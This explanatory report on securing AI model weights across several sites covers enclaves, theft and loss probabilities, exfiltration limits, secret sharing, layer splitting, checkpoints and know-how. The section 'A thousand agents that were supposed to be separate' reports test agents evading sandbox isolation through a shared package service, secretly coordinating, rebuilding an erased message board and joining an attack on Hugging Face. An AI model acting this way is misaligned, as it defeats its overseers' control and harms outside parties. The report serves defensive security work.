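Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, puts a developer's most valuable models in a "Weight Enclave". This isolated part of the network also holds every system that needs direct access to the models' weights, whether to train, fine-tune or run the models or to study their internals. A developer may have several enclaves, each confined to one facility, but no network may connect one directly to another. Anything too large for an enclave's capped outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted drives.

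The enclaves sit within a wider SL5 Network, which may span several facilities, including remote offices, but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies.

Using devices from different makers matters because a flaw in one company's software could otherwise defeat both. Suppose, for illustration, that each device has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 1 in 10,000. If the devices are identical, the chance stays at 1 in 100, and the second device adds no protection against this kind of failure.

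Under these rules, the fictional developer would need separate enclaves at A and B, and the nightly backup could no longer run over a direct connection between them. C could fine-tune M only if it became an enclave too, because fine-tuning requires direct access to the weights. So an intruder on the network could no longer simply load B's files onto C's chips.

Some links between the enclaves would remain. Both receive code from the wider network through controlled boundaries, and the standard requires the developer to test and sign all of that code first. If both enclaves relied on the same signing key, anyone who obtained it might be able to run code in both. The chips accept only firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer, so two enclaves with the same make of chip depend on the same manufacturer's keys. The strict rule about different suppliers applies to the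 encryption devices, while for other equipment the standard calls for a diverse supply base "where feasible".

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so an assessor cannot assume that two enclaves in one facility would survive the same fire.

### Training one model at several sites

The rule of one facility per enclave conflicts with one reason for having several sites, which is to train models across them. Guo and Tomlinson explain that training across data centres gets around the limits on space, power and cooling at any one of them, and makes it possible to train larger models quickly and tolerate faults. Their example is Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can work together on training almost in real time.

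Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept the traffic or secretly insert a machine between the two ends. They propose no measure specifically for these links in their chapter on possible solutions, but they do recommend "zero trust", under which a system checks every user, device and request, even from inside the network. This would help if each site applied it to the others. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

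In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance connection can be made safe against the most capable states, even with several approved encryption devices in series. If none can, large transfers would have to be carried on drives, which would severely restrict training across sites or rule it out. They mention one speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Each site would work alone and exchange updates with the others once a day on physical drives.

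Sites that train one model together count as one for misuse while the run lasts, because they pool their capability however the updates travel between them. For theft, the way the updates travel matters. Two sites that both hold weights count as one if a permanent fast link connects them, unless somebody can show that an intruder at one could not get into the other. They might still count as two if they exchange encrypted drives daily and send the keys separately.

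### Site, model or organisation

A rule for combined risk also needs a unit of account, the thing for which someone totals the risk and takes responsibility. The obvious candidates are the site, the model and the organisation, but each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it groups at the fictional developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Everything inside A, then B, then C | M from B running on C's chips |
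| Model | The copies of M at A and B, with the checkpoints | C's chips and code, and any other models |
| Organisation | All three sites | Chips or copies that belong to other firms |

Assets can be grouped by site, model or organisation. Grouping by site is the natural choice for assessing guards, fences and fire risk. Grouping by model suits theft of weights, since a thief needs only one copy from anywhere. Only grouping by organisation puts B and C together, but it is too coarse to show which lock needs attention.

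The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets some requirements for the organisation as a whole and others for each model. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and it applies to providers of the most advanced models. Each provider adopts one safety framework, taking into account all the models it is developing, selling or using. It then carries out a full risk assessment for each model. The provider identifies the systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) from that model, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not.

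The model-by-model procedure treats chips as part of a model's circumstances. Assessors should consider the computing resources they can reasonably foresee being available to run the model. A provider also chooses trigger points for lighter evaluations between the full ones, and may define them by the amount of computing used to run the model. A thorough assessment of M could therefore take C's 2,000 H100-equivalents into account, but only if the assessor already regarded them as available to M. Whether they are available depends on the links between B and C, so assessors need the results of the link tests before they can begin the model-by-model procedure.

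According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code also requires providers to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models, and to prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage. The registry would supply the first two kinds of entry on the list, the copies and the checkpoints. At the fictional developer, it would contain A and B, but even a complete registry would omit C, because C stores no copy of M.

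If every entry in the list names its site, its model and the organisations that own and operate it, an assessor can later group the entries by site, model or organisation, so the developer does not have to choose a single unit when it makes the list. The search for entries should start with the organisation and extend to anything outside it that the organisation can command or that can command the organisation's holdings. The assessor can then use these links to decide which entries count together.

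This is worth doing early because, according to one of the Code's recitals, information about what led up to a serious incident may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of the incident.

### A thousand agents that were supposed to be separate

In July 2026, an assumption of separation failed at OpenAI during a test of how well several of its models could attack software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

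Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from their data. The counts are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the isolation failed.

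Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all of them could download software packages from the same internal service. METR understood that this service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. An inventory of sandboxes would have contained more than a thousand separate entries. A reviewer could have approved every one and still missed the connection between them, because the shared service might not have been on the list.

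An inventory of privileged accounts would not have revealed it either. METR found that the agents could send messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. The list therefore needs a sixth kind of entry for any service that more than one holding uses, noting what each user can write there and what the others can read. For the fictional developer, this might include a server from which both B and C get software updates, even if no administrator's account works at both.

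The shared service also changed what the agents could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations. METR reports that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Testing the agents one at a time could not have measured this joint capability.

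In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating. Security staff blocked one known route and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board.

An inventory could have helped here only if someone had been responsible for keeping it up to date. The team that saw the message board in May would have needed someone to report it to, and that person would have needed the authority to have the affected sandboxes treated as one until the link was gone. An assessor should also repeat the tests after a fix, because the July repair erased the messages but left the agents able to send more.

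OpenAI says it has built more controls since the incident so that one compromised task or supporting service cannot by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. These controls apply the single-failure test from the procedure above as a design rule. The company is also investing in continuous tests of these boundaries with simulated attacks.

A smaller developer could begin with a simple trial. Staff place a harmless marked file at one holding, and a team with ordinary access to the other tries to find it or send a reply. Success proves that the holdings are linked, but failure is much weaker evidence that they are separate. OpenAI, for example, had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service.

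## Full copies of the same weights at several sites

The fictional developer has one copy of M running at Site A and another in the archive at Site B. Because the copies are identical, stealing both does no more harm than stealing one, but the second copy changes how likely theft and total loss are.

### The chance of a theft and the chance of losing everything

Let p be the chance that thieves succeed at a given site within a year. The site escapes with probability 1 − p. Suppose that n sites each hold a copy and that their fates are independent, so that a theft at one site makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. All n sites then escape with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one theft is

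1 − (1 − p)^n

For loss, let p be the chance that a fire, an attack or a mistake destroys the copy at a given site within a year. The developer loses the model only if every copy goes. Under independence, the chance of that is

p^n

This example assumes that each site has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of destruction a year, because equal figures make the results easier to compare. (These and the other probabilities and costs below are invented.) With a single copy, the chances of theft and total loss are both 2%. With copies at A and B, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, and the chance of losing both copies is 0.02² = 0.04%. The second copy nearly doubles the risk of theft and divides the risk of total loss by 50.

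The number n counts the places that would each need a separate breach, which may be far smaller than the number of files. At 80 gigabytes per chip, Site A's 4,000 H100s have enough memory for 160 copies of a two-terabyte model. If one breach opens the whole site, those 160 copies count as one. A forgotten copy on a test server adds one to n for theft but offers little protection against loss, because nobody will think of restoring M from it.

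Sites seldom have equal security. If the chance of theft is 0.5% at A and 5% at B, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.995 × 0.95, or about 5.5%. Perfect security at A would only bring this down to 5%, so the developer should spend its next dollar at B.

A developer can replace a destroyed copy but cannot undo a theft, so the risk of theft accumulates over the years. At 2% a year for each site, the chance of at least one theft from the pair over ten years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The 0.04% figure for loss applies if a destroyed copy is not replaced that year. If the developer always replaces a destroyed copy within a week, separate accidents cause a total loss only when they happen within a week of each other, which has a chance of about 2 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 7/365, or 0.0015% a year.

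### When one failure reaches both copies

Independent failure is a poor assumption for copies A and B, since someone using the cluster administrator's account could delete both in one evening. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that such failures can defeat the purpose of having spares, and they date the nuclear industry's first guidance on modelling them to 1975.

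The simplest way to include them is the beta-factor model, which divides p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every site at once, and the rest comes from causes that strike one site at a time. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's help page, describes a version that ignores the chance of several separate failures happening together. That chance is easy to include with two sites, so the calculation below does so.

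Suppose a fifth of the 2% is shared, so β = 0.2. The shared event then has a chance of 0.4% a year, and each site has a further 1.6% of its own. The developer loses both copies if the shared event happens, or if it does not happen but both separate ones do:

0.004 + 0.996 × 0.016² = 0.43%

The developer avoids theft altogether only if the shared event and both separate ones fail to happen. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

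1 − 0.996 × 0.984² = 3.56%

The chance of total loss is about ten times what it would be if the sites were independent (0.43% instead of 0.04%), while the chance of at least one theft is lower (3.56% instead of 3.96%).

An example with 10,000 developers, each with two such sites, shows why these move in opposite directions. Over a year, thieves succeed at about 400 of the 20,000 sites. If the thefts are independent, about 4 developers suffer a theft at both sites, so 396 suffer at least one. If a fifth of the risk is shared, the total is still about 400 thefts, but about 43 developers suffer two and only about 356 suffer any. Correlation concentrates the thefts on fewer developers, and a second theft from the same developer adds no harm. Correlation also concentrates fires and deletions on fewer developers, but in those cases the second event destroys the model.

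In symbols, the chance of at least one event equals the chance at A plus the chance at B minus the chance of both. If the first two stay fixed, anything that raises the chance of both must lower the chance of at least one by the same amount. (The figures above differ slightly from this because a shared and a separate event can happen in the same year, which leaves each site's total at 1.994% instead of 2%.)

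The calculation assumes that each site's risk stays at 2%. Giving both sites the same password would probably raise that risk, because intruders would have a new way into each site, so the calculation is not a reason to do it.

The effect of using different suppliers also depends on how the protections are arranged. The SL5 Standard places two encryption devices in a row, and an attacker has to defeat both, so buying them from different makers makes theft harder. Sites A and B each hold a full copy, and a thief needs only one. If the sites use different security products, a single flaw is less likely to destroy both copies, but a thief can choose which product to attack.

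The next table shows how much depends on β, with p still at 2%.

| Shared fraction β | At least one theft | Both copies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 3.86% | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 3.56% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.97% | 1.01% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

An assessor who knows p but not β can still estimate the chance of theft to within a factor of two. The chance of total loss varies by a factor of 50 depending on β, so estimating β matters mostly for assessing loss.

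### How nuclear analysts treat neighbouring reactors

The nuclear industry has a similar problem with reactors that share a site. According to the IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), 139 of the world's 191 nuclear power sites have more than one reactor. Safety studies have usually examined one reactor and assumed that its neighbours were safe, although they normally consider some of the equipment that reactors share. In 2011 an earthquake caused a tsunami that led to core damage and radioactive releases at three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. By then, specialists had known for more than three decades that several reactors could fail together.

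The IAEA method starts from the existing study of each reactor and adds the interactions between reactors, both helpful and harmful. For instance, analysts ask whether an accident at one reactor could start or worsen an accident at another. They commonly report how often core damage would occur in at least one reactor on the site, or in several together. An AI assessor needs the "at least one" kind of figure for theft of the weights and the "several together" kind for their loss.

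When nuclear analysts can describe how a shared cause works, they can model it separately instead of including it in β. The IAEA explains that the common-cause term covers potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the model does not represent explicitly. For the fictional developer, the administrator's account should therefore be a separate item with its own probability. β then covers whatever the link tests missed, such as an unknown flaw in software that both sites use. Including the account in β as well would count it twice.

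Some links also work in only one direction, which the beta-factor model can't represent because it treats all sites alike. An intruder at A can use the backup password to reach B, but an intruder at B won't find that password. Suppose something destroys A's copy in 2% of years, and in a quarter of those cases an intruder also uses the password to delete B's. The chance of losing both copies this way is 0.5% a year, more than the 0.43% that the symmetrical calculation gave for all causes together.

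The hardest part of applying the nuclear method to AI sites is getting the data. Nuclear analysts can take a typical β from the pooled records of many plants and combine it with a failure rate for the plant they are assessing. They also have collections of actual events, such as the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022). No comparable record seems to exist for AI sites, so β = 0.2 is no better supported than 0.05 or 0.5, and an assessor should report results for a range of values.

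### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also slow theft by limiting how much data leaves each site. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever method they used.

Suppose M takes up two terabytes, and the hardware at Site A limits outgoing data to 2 gigabytes a day. Copying M out would then take 1,000 days. Site B has the same limit, so the reviewers of both sites report 1,000 days. But because the copies are identical, a thief with access to both sites could take the first terabyte from A while taking the second from B, and would have the whole model in 500 days. To get back to 1,000 days, the developer has to halve each limit to 1 gigabyte a day.

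For a model of size S at sites with daily limits r₁, r₂ and so on, the time T that the whole model needs to leave is

T = S / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If a thief would need 1,000 days to extract M from A and 250 days to extract it from B, extracting it from both at once would take 200 days. The rates can be added here, although adding did not work for the copies themselves, because the thief can take different parts of M from each site.

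A thief who has entered only one site still needs 1,000 days, but the developer should quote the 500 days needed with access to both, because an attacker who can keep an operation undetected for a year or more may well have the resources to enter both sites. Compressing the weights would shorten the time needed, so RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its stored size. A tenfold reduction would cut the 500 days to 50.

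RAND suggests a limit on the total that researchers can take out, but not on the total that can leave several sites. For SL3, one suggestion is to let each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month and to cap the number of such accounts at, for example, 50, which limits the total to 50 gigabytes a month. For SL4, the suggested limit for a protected store of weights is about 5% of the model's size per year across all the store's connections, so the whole model would take 20 years to leave. But RAND also allows several such stores, each with its own copy, and sets no total limit for them. With two stores, the whole model could leave in 10 years, or in one year if its effective size were ten times smaller.

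The SL5 Standard has the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to set the limit for Weight Enclaves according to the model's size and the threats they expect, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. They also allow several enclaves at different facilities, but they don't require the combined limits of enclaves that hold the same model to meet the target. A developer could therefore limit each of two enclaves so that theft would take 1,000 days, believe it had followed the standard, and have 500 days of protection. A careful developer could add up the limits in its own threat model, but the standard would be clearer if it set one target for all the enclaves that hold the same model.

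Lower limits reduce how much text a site can send to its users. Two gigabytes is more than 300 million words of plain English, enough to send 500 words a day to 600,000 people. Halving the limit at A would halve the number of people it could serve at that rate. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Compressing the answers would also help. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to shrink chat text to about a tenth of its size.

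The developer also doesn't have to divide the allowance equally. B is an archive and serves no users, so it could have 0.02 gigabytes a day, leaving 1.98 for A. The total is still 2 gigabytes a day, so copying M out would still take 1,000 days.

However, this makes the archive awkward to use. At 0.02 gigabytes a day, restoring M from B over the network would take 100,000 days. Initially copying M from A to B would take more than 1,000 days, even if A sent nothing else. Staff would have to carry the files on encrypted drives, which would bypass the limit and move the whole model at once.

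The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The usefulness of a limit must depend partly on how quickly the developer detects intruders. A limit that makes copying the weights take 500 days is valuable to a developer that usually finds intruders within 100 days. It is much less useful to one that never finds them, although the stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm, but adds that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

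### Centralising copies and keeping backups

From SL2 upwards, RAND considers it critical to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, because many other protections depend on this. At SL2, a developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, the developer must keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees cannot make extra copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each authorised copy of the full weights, and at most 20 people can make such copies.

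The formula for theft supports this advice, because each untracked copy that a thief could reach separately adds to n and probably has a higher p than the official copies. RAND does expect that a developer may need separate copies for training, research and serving users, so it does not recommend keeping only one. It says little about how many backups are worth having, since protection against loss is outside the scope of its report.

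A rough calculation can test whether a backup is worthwhile. Suppose it would cost $100 million to train M again, and a theft would do $1 billion of harm. With p at 2% and β at 0.2, a second copy with the same protection as the first raises the chance of theft from 2% to 3.56%, which adds about $16 million a year to the expected harm. It lowers the chance of total loss from 2% to 0.43%, which saves about $1.6 million a year. On these figures, the second copy is not worthwhile. If theft and total loss did equal harm, the two effects would cancel, because with the same p and β for both, the chance of theft rises by as much as the chance of total loss falls.

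The result changes if the backup is much harder to steal than the running copy. An archive has no users to serve, so the developer can disconnect it from every network and keep the drives encrypted in a vault. If fires and accidents are as likely there as before, the backup saves the same $1.6 million. It is then worth keeping if it raises the annual chance of theft by less than about 0.16 percentage points. The case for backups is therefore strongest for copies that nobody uses day to day and much weaker for a second running copy, though a developer might still want one for other reasons, such as serving more users.

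Outsiders would probably bear much of the harm from a stolen model, while the developer would pay to retrain a lost one. A developer that considered only its own losses might therefore keep more copies, or protect them less, than the public would want.

Further copies are harder to justify. If a fifth of the risk is shared, a third copy at another site raises the chance of theft from 3.56% to 5.10% but lowers the chance of total loss only from 0.43% to 0.40%, compared with 0.0008% if the risks were independent. The shared event alone has a 0.40% chance of happening, and more copies would not reduce that, so the developer would do better to remove a shared cause.

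Central management can itself be a shared cause. If one team controls every location, a dishonest or careless member may be able to delete every copy. The developer can avoid this by keeping one register of copies and one procedure for approving new ones, while giving the power to delete at each site to different people. (It could also divide the weights so that no site has a usable copy, but that requires a different calculation.)

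At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost encryption key, so that an attacker cannot exploit the recovery process. If A and B relied on one such key, losing it would make both copies of M permanently unusable. If each site had its own key, losing one would make only that site's copy unusable, and the developer could replace it from the other site.

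## Split weights, checkpoints and know-how held apart

So far, every copy of M has been complete. A developer could instead divide M among its sites so that none of them has a usable model. The risk at each site might then be close to zero, but anyone who collected all the parts would have M. Some holdings, such as a fine-tuning file at one site and the model it modifies at another, depend on each other in this way even though nobody planned it.

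### Shares that reveal nothing alone

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide data into n shares so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. The method treats the data as a number and draws a random curve whose height at x = 0 is that number. Each share is the height of the curve at some other point. When k is 2, the curve is a straight line, which takes two points to determine.

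Suppose the secret is 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the numbers 0 to 10 exist and counting goes back to 0 after 10. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and computes share x as 7 + 5x:

- Share 1 is 7 + 5 = 12, which becomes 1.
- Share 2 is 7 + 10 = 17, which becomes 6.
- Share 3 is 7 + 15 = 22, which becomes 0.

Someone with shares 1 and 2 subtracts them to get the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, then subtracts the slope from share 1 to get the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Someone with only share 1 learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret fits exactly one slope and every slope was equally likely. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, 1 with a slope of 0, 2 with a slope of 10, and so on through all eleven numbers.

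Adding fractions gives false alarms here. If a regulator counts each share as half a threshold, shares 1 and 2 correctly add up to 1. But two copies of share 1 also add up to 1, the same false alarm as with full copies of M. So do share 1 of M and share 2 of another model, which restore neither model. With the invented threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents from earlier, a site with one share and 2,500 H100-equivalents also reaches 1, although its chips have no model to run. The assessor has to count the distinct shares of the same secret and compare that number with k, because fewer than k shares, even k − 1, do no harm.

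If each of three sites holds one share of a secret and any two shares restore it, a thief has to succeed at two sites, and the developer can still recover the secret after losing one share. With the earlier figure of 2% a year for each site and independent failures, the annual chances of theft and total loss are both about 0.12%. With two full copies, the chance of theft was 3.96% and the chance of total loss was 0.04%.

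Those figures cover a single year, but a thief could take one share now and another later. Shamir's remedy is to periodically draw a new random line through the same secret and replace all the shares with a new edition. With a new slope of 2, share 2 becomes 7 + 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. A thief who combines this with the old share 1 gets a slope of −1 and a secret of 2 instead of 7. Shares can therefore be combined to recover the secret only if they come from the same edition, so the asset list needs to record each share's edition.

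The link tests still apply. Shares at A and C would give no protection against the cluster administrator, whose account opens both sites.

Shamir had encryption keys in mind. A share can be as large as the original data, so three shares of a two-terabyte model could take up six terabytes. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, so the developer can encrypt M, store the encrypted file anywhere and divide only the key. This works well for the archive at B, but less well for A, because M has to be whole and unencrypted somewhere while it runs.

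### Splitting a model by layers

Some methods can compute on shares or encrypted numbers without putting the original together, but they are slow. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, cited overheads of more than 24 times for each multiplication under one method and more than 1,000 times under another. They studied splitting the model by layers instead, which adds little computation. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next, so one party can hold the first layer and another the rest, and neither can run or train the model alone.

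However, someone who has most of a model's layers may be able to rebuild the others, because layers are not random shares. To measure how much work this would take, the DeepMind researchers trained a model, reset one layer to random numbers and counted the training steps needed to restore the original performance. They assumed that the attacker had all the training data and the rest of the model.

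Two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, both needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully. ResNet50 needed much less training than AlexNet to get half or 80% of the way back. Martic and colleagues attribute this to its residual connections, which let information skip layers and so spread what the model has learned across the network. Large language models also have residual connections, so partially restoring them may also take fairly little training.

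Models that had learned to play video games were harder to complete than the image classifiers. Resetting a layer made them play badly, so they no longer generated useful experience to learn from. Completion became much easier when the researchers kept a store of the trained model's past games. Training records at one site can therefore make an incomplete model at another site more valuable.

Some layers had a hundred to a thousand times as many weights as others, but their size did not explain how hard they were to replace. *LoREnc* (2026) gives similar evidence from a method that withholds a compact part of a model's weights. Without that part, an image generator produced badly degraded pictures, and fine-tuning on up to 100,000 samples did not meaningfully restore their quality, though the test allowed only one pass through the data. A reviewer who judges a site by the share of the file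 it holds could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The figure of 40% is an upper bound, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and expected that much faster ones exist. Suppose that training M again would cost $100 million, an invented figure. If the 40% bound held for M, someone with all but one layer would need at most $40 million to recover the model. That may be too much for a criminal gang, but it would be a low price for a state that wanted M and already had the chips. With Shamir's shares, by contrast, no amount of computing can make up for a missing share.

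Having more of a model's layers makes the rest easier to replace. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that, for three small image classifiers, having more layers reduced the training data needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The risk therefore grows gradually as someone collects layers, rather than appearing all at once with the last one.

### Tests on language models

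*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described the existing body of work on splitting models for shared control as relatively small. Two later papers on language models suggest different conclusions.

*All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes a way to replace a block of layers lost when a computer fails during training, using the neighbouring blocks instead of going back to a checkpoint. In early tests on a model with 500 million weights, each block except the first and last had a 16% chance of failure. The researchers compared ways of filling the gap, such as copying the previous block or averaging the two neighbours. The method relies on earlier findings that language models tolerate missing layers, partly because neighbouring layers can substitute for each other. If so, keeping one block of M at a separate site would give M rather weak protection.

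*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) comes from Pluralis Research, which develops systems for training models on many participants' computers. Each participant holds one block of the model, but someone could collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, the researchers try to make the blocks incompatible with each other.

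Their defence is to change the blocks regularly in ways that cancel out. Suppose one block multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 4, for a total of 12. If the system doubles the first number and halves the second, the blocks multiply by 6 and 2, which still gives 12. But the old first block and the new second block give 3 × 2 = 6, which is wrong. In a real model, the system multiplies by a large random table of numbers and its inverse, so nobody can realistically guess the correction. This resembles replacing Shamir's shares, except that the model can keep running. A change every 30 seconds slowed a model with about a billion weights by around 3%.

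To test the defence, Long and colleagues stitched together layers taken from that model, Llama 3.2 1B, at different moments. The stitched model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights (lower perplexity means a model predicts text better). Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a new model to the same level.

That is a high cost, but the test has limits. The researchers chose a perplexity of 20 as their target, so the test did not measure the cost of restoring everything the original model could do. They broke the match at every layer, whereas a thief with half of M from each of two sites would have only one mismatch to repair. They also ran everything on a single machine. Long and colleagues describe another attack that would cut the cost almost to zero if it worked, though they consider it impractical and easy to prevent.

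As with Shamir's shares, the asset list should record when the parts last changed. If the developer changes them regularly, a thief has to take them at nearly the same time or do extra work to make them fit together.

### Early, late and unfinished checkpoints

Each checkpoint contains a complete model as it stood at one point in training. Suppose the $100 million cost of training M builds up evenly. A thief who took a checkpoint from 70% of the way through, along with its optimizer data, the training data and the code, would need another $30 million to finish. With a checkpoint from 90% of the way through, the thief would need only $10 million. Taking both would save $90 million, not $160 million, because the later checkpoint includes the work behind the earlier one. For checkpoints from one training run, the assessor should therefore use the largest saving, not the sum.

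A checkpoint's risk depends on the training stage it comes from as well as its age. Developers usually give a model most of its knowledge in a first, expensive stage, then teach it to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. A checkpoint saved between the two stages may have nearly all of M's abilities without its refusals.

| Holding | Worth to someone with nothing else of M's | Adds for someone who has the final weights |
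|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | A weaker model and a head start on training | Little for running M, but a point from which to train it differently |
| Checkpoint before safety training | Most of M's abilities, in a form that is harder to use | A version that may refuse less |
| Final weights | The working model | Nothing |
| Small fine-tuning addition | Nothing | A special skill or a change in behaviour |

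The entries in this table are inferred from what the files contain. The splitting experiments above provide no figures for it because none of them compared checkpoints from different stages of one run.

The second row is the most uncertain. The earlier checkpoint saves a thief only a day if removing the refusals from the final weights takes a day, but it is worth much more if removal takes months or damages the model. The developer could measure the time and damage on M before deciding how closely to guard the earlier checkpoint.

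### Small additions that need a base model

A fine-tuning addition is a file of changes to an existing model, called the base model. One common type, low-rank adaptation, stores the changes to a large table of weights as two thin tables that multiply together to give the full set of changes. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 128 times fewer.

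If the same ratio held for a whole two-terabyte model, the addition would be about 16 gigabytes. At the earlier limit of 2 gigabytes a day, it could leave a site in eight days, while the full model would take 1,000.

The risk from a stolen addition depends on whether the thief can get its base model. An addition to M is useless without M, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief who steals an addition to one gets the whole specialised model. The asset list should therefore name the base of every addition and note who can get it. A limit on outgoing data that the developer set for a model the size of M does little to stop the theft of additions, because they are small files.

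Engineers can also merge two full models of the same design by averaging their weights, or merge two additions by applying both sets of changes to the same base. The additions' changes to the weights add up, but their effects on behaviour may not. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer only when some internal signal exceeds 1, and each of two additions alone raises that signal from 0 to 0.6. Reviewers who test the additions separately never see the harmful answer, but with both in place the signal could reach 1.2.

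Real networks are far more complicated, so this example shows only that two passed tests do not guarantee a safe merged model. Somebody has to build and test the merged model to find out whether it is safe. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work, since ten additions to one base can be combined in 1,013 ways. The developer could start with the additions at linked sites and those that staff plan to use together.

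### When know-how adds to weights or chips

The remaining kind of holding, know-how, need not be stored in a file. RAND's July 2026 report defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it efficiently. A stolen copy of M gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. That person can, however, use the method again for every later model.

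Training know-how multiplies the value of chips. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose Site A has unpublished methods that would halve the computing needed for a training run. With them, the 2,000 H100-equivalents at Site C could do the work of 4,000. The methods add nothing without chips, and they add ten times as much effective computing with 20,000 chips as with 2,000. An additive rule would give them the same score however many chips were available.

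Know-how about improving finished models instead makes weights more valuable. RAND warns that such methods are often cheap and could let small teams, or even individuals, make public models more capable. If C's fine-tuning code contains unpublished methods that would improve its open-weight model, the 10 units of harm assumed earlier for C alone may be too low.

Know-how about running models could move a holding across a threshold by making weights usable at a site that previously had too few chips. For example, the model with 166.7 billion weights mentioned earlier is slightly too large in 16-bit form for a machine with four H100s. Stored as 8-bit numbers, its weights take up about 167 gigabytes and fit easily.

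However, 8-bit methods are public, so a site that holds a description of one adds nothing to the combined risk. Know-how also adds little if it is out of date or suits only one type of model. RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a thief who has M may already have part of what the engineers at C know.

Know-how also does not entirely replace chips. RAND gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, but analysts estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

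### Keeping know-how in compartments

RAND consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation or looking over somebody's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of these methods, including exploiting exposed passwords and former employees. Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone who can explain a method in a few sentences.

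The report sets out five security levels for insights, which build on RAND's levels for weights. A developer may choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That seems reasonable when an insight is useful only to someone with a huge cluster, because most attackers who can get past level 2 would not have one. It is a poor choice for a method that improves public models and needs little compute, since those attackers already have everything else they need.

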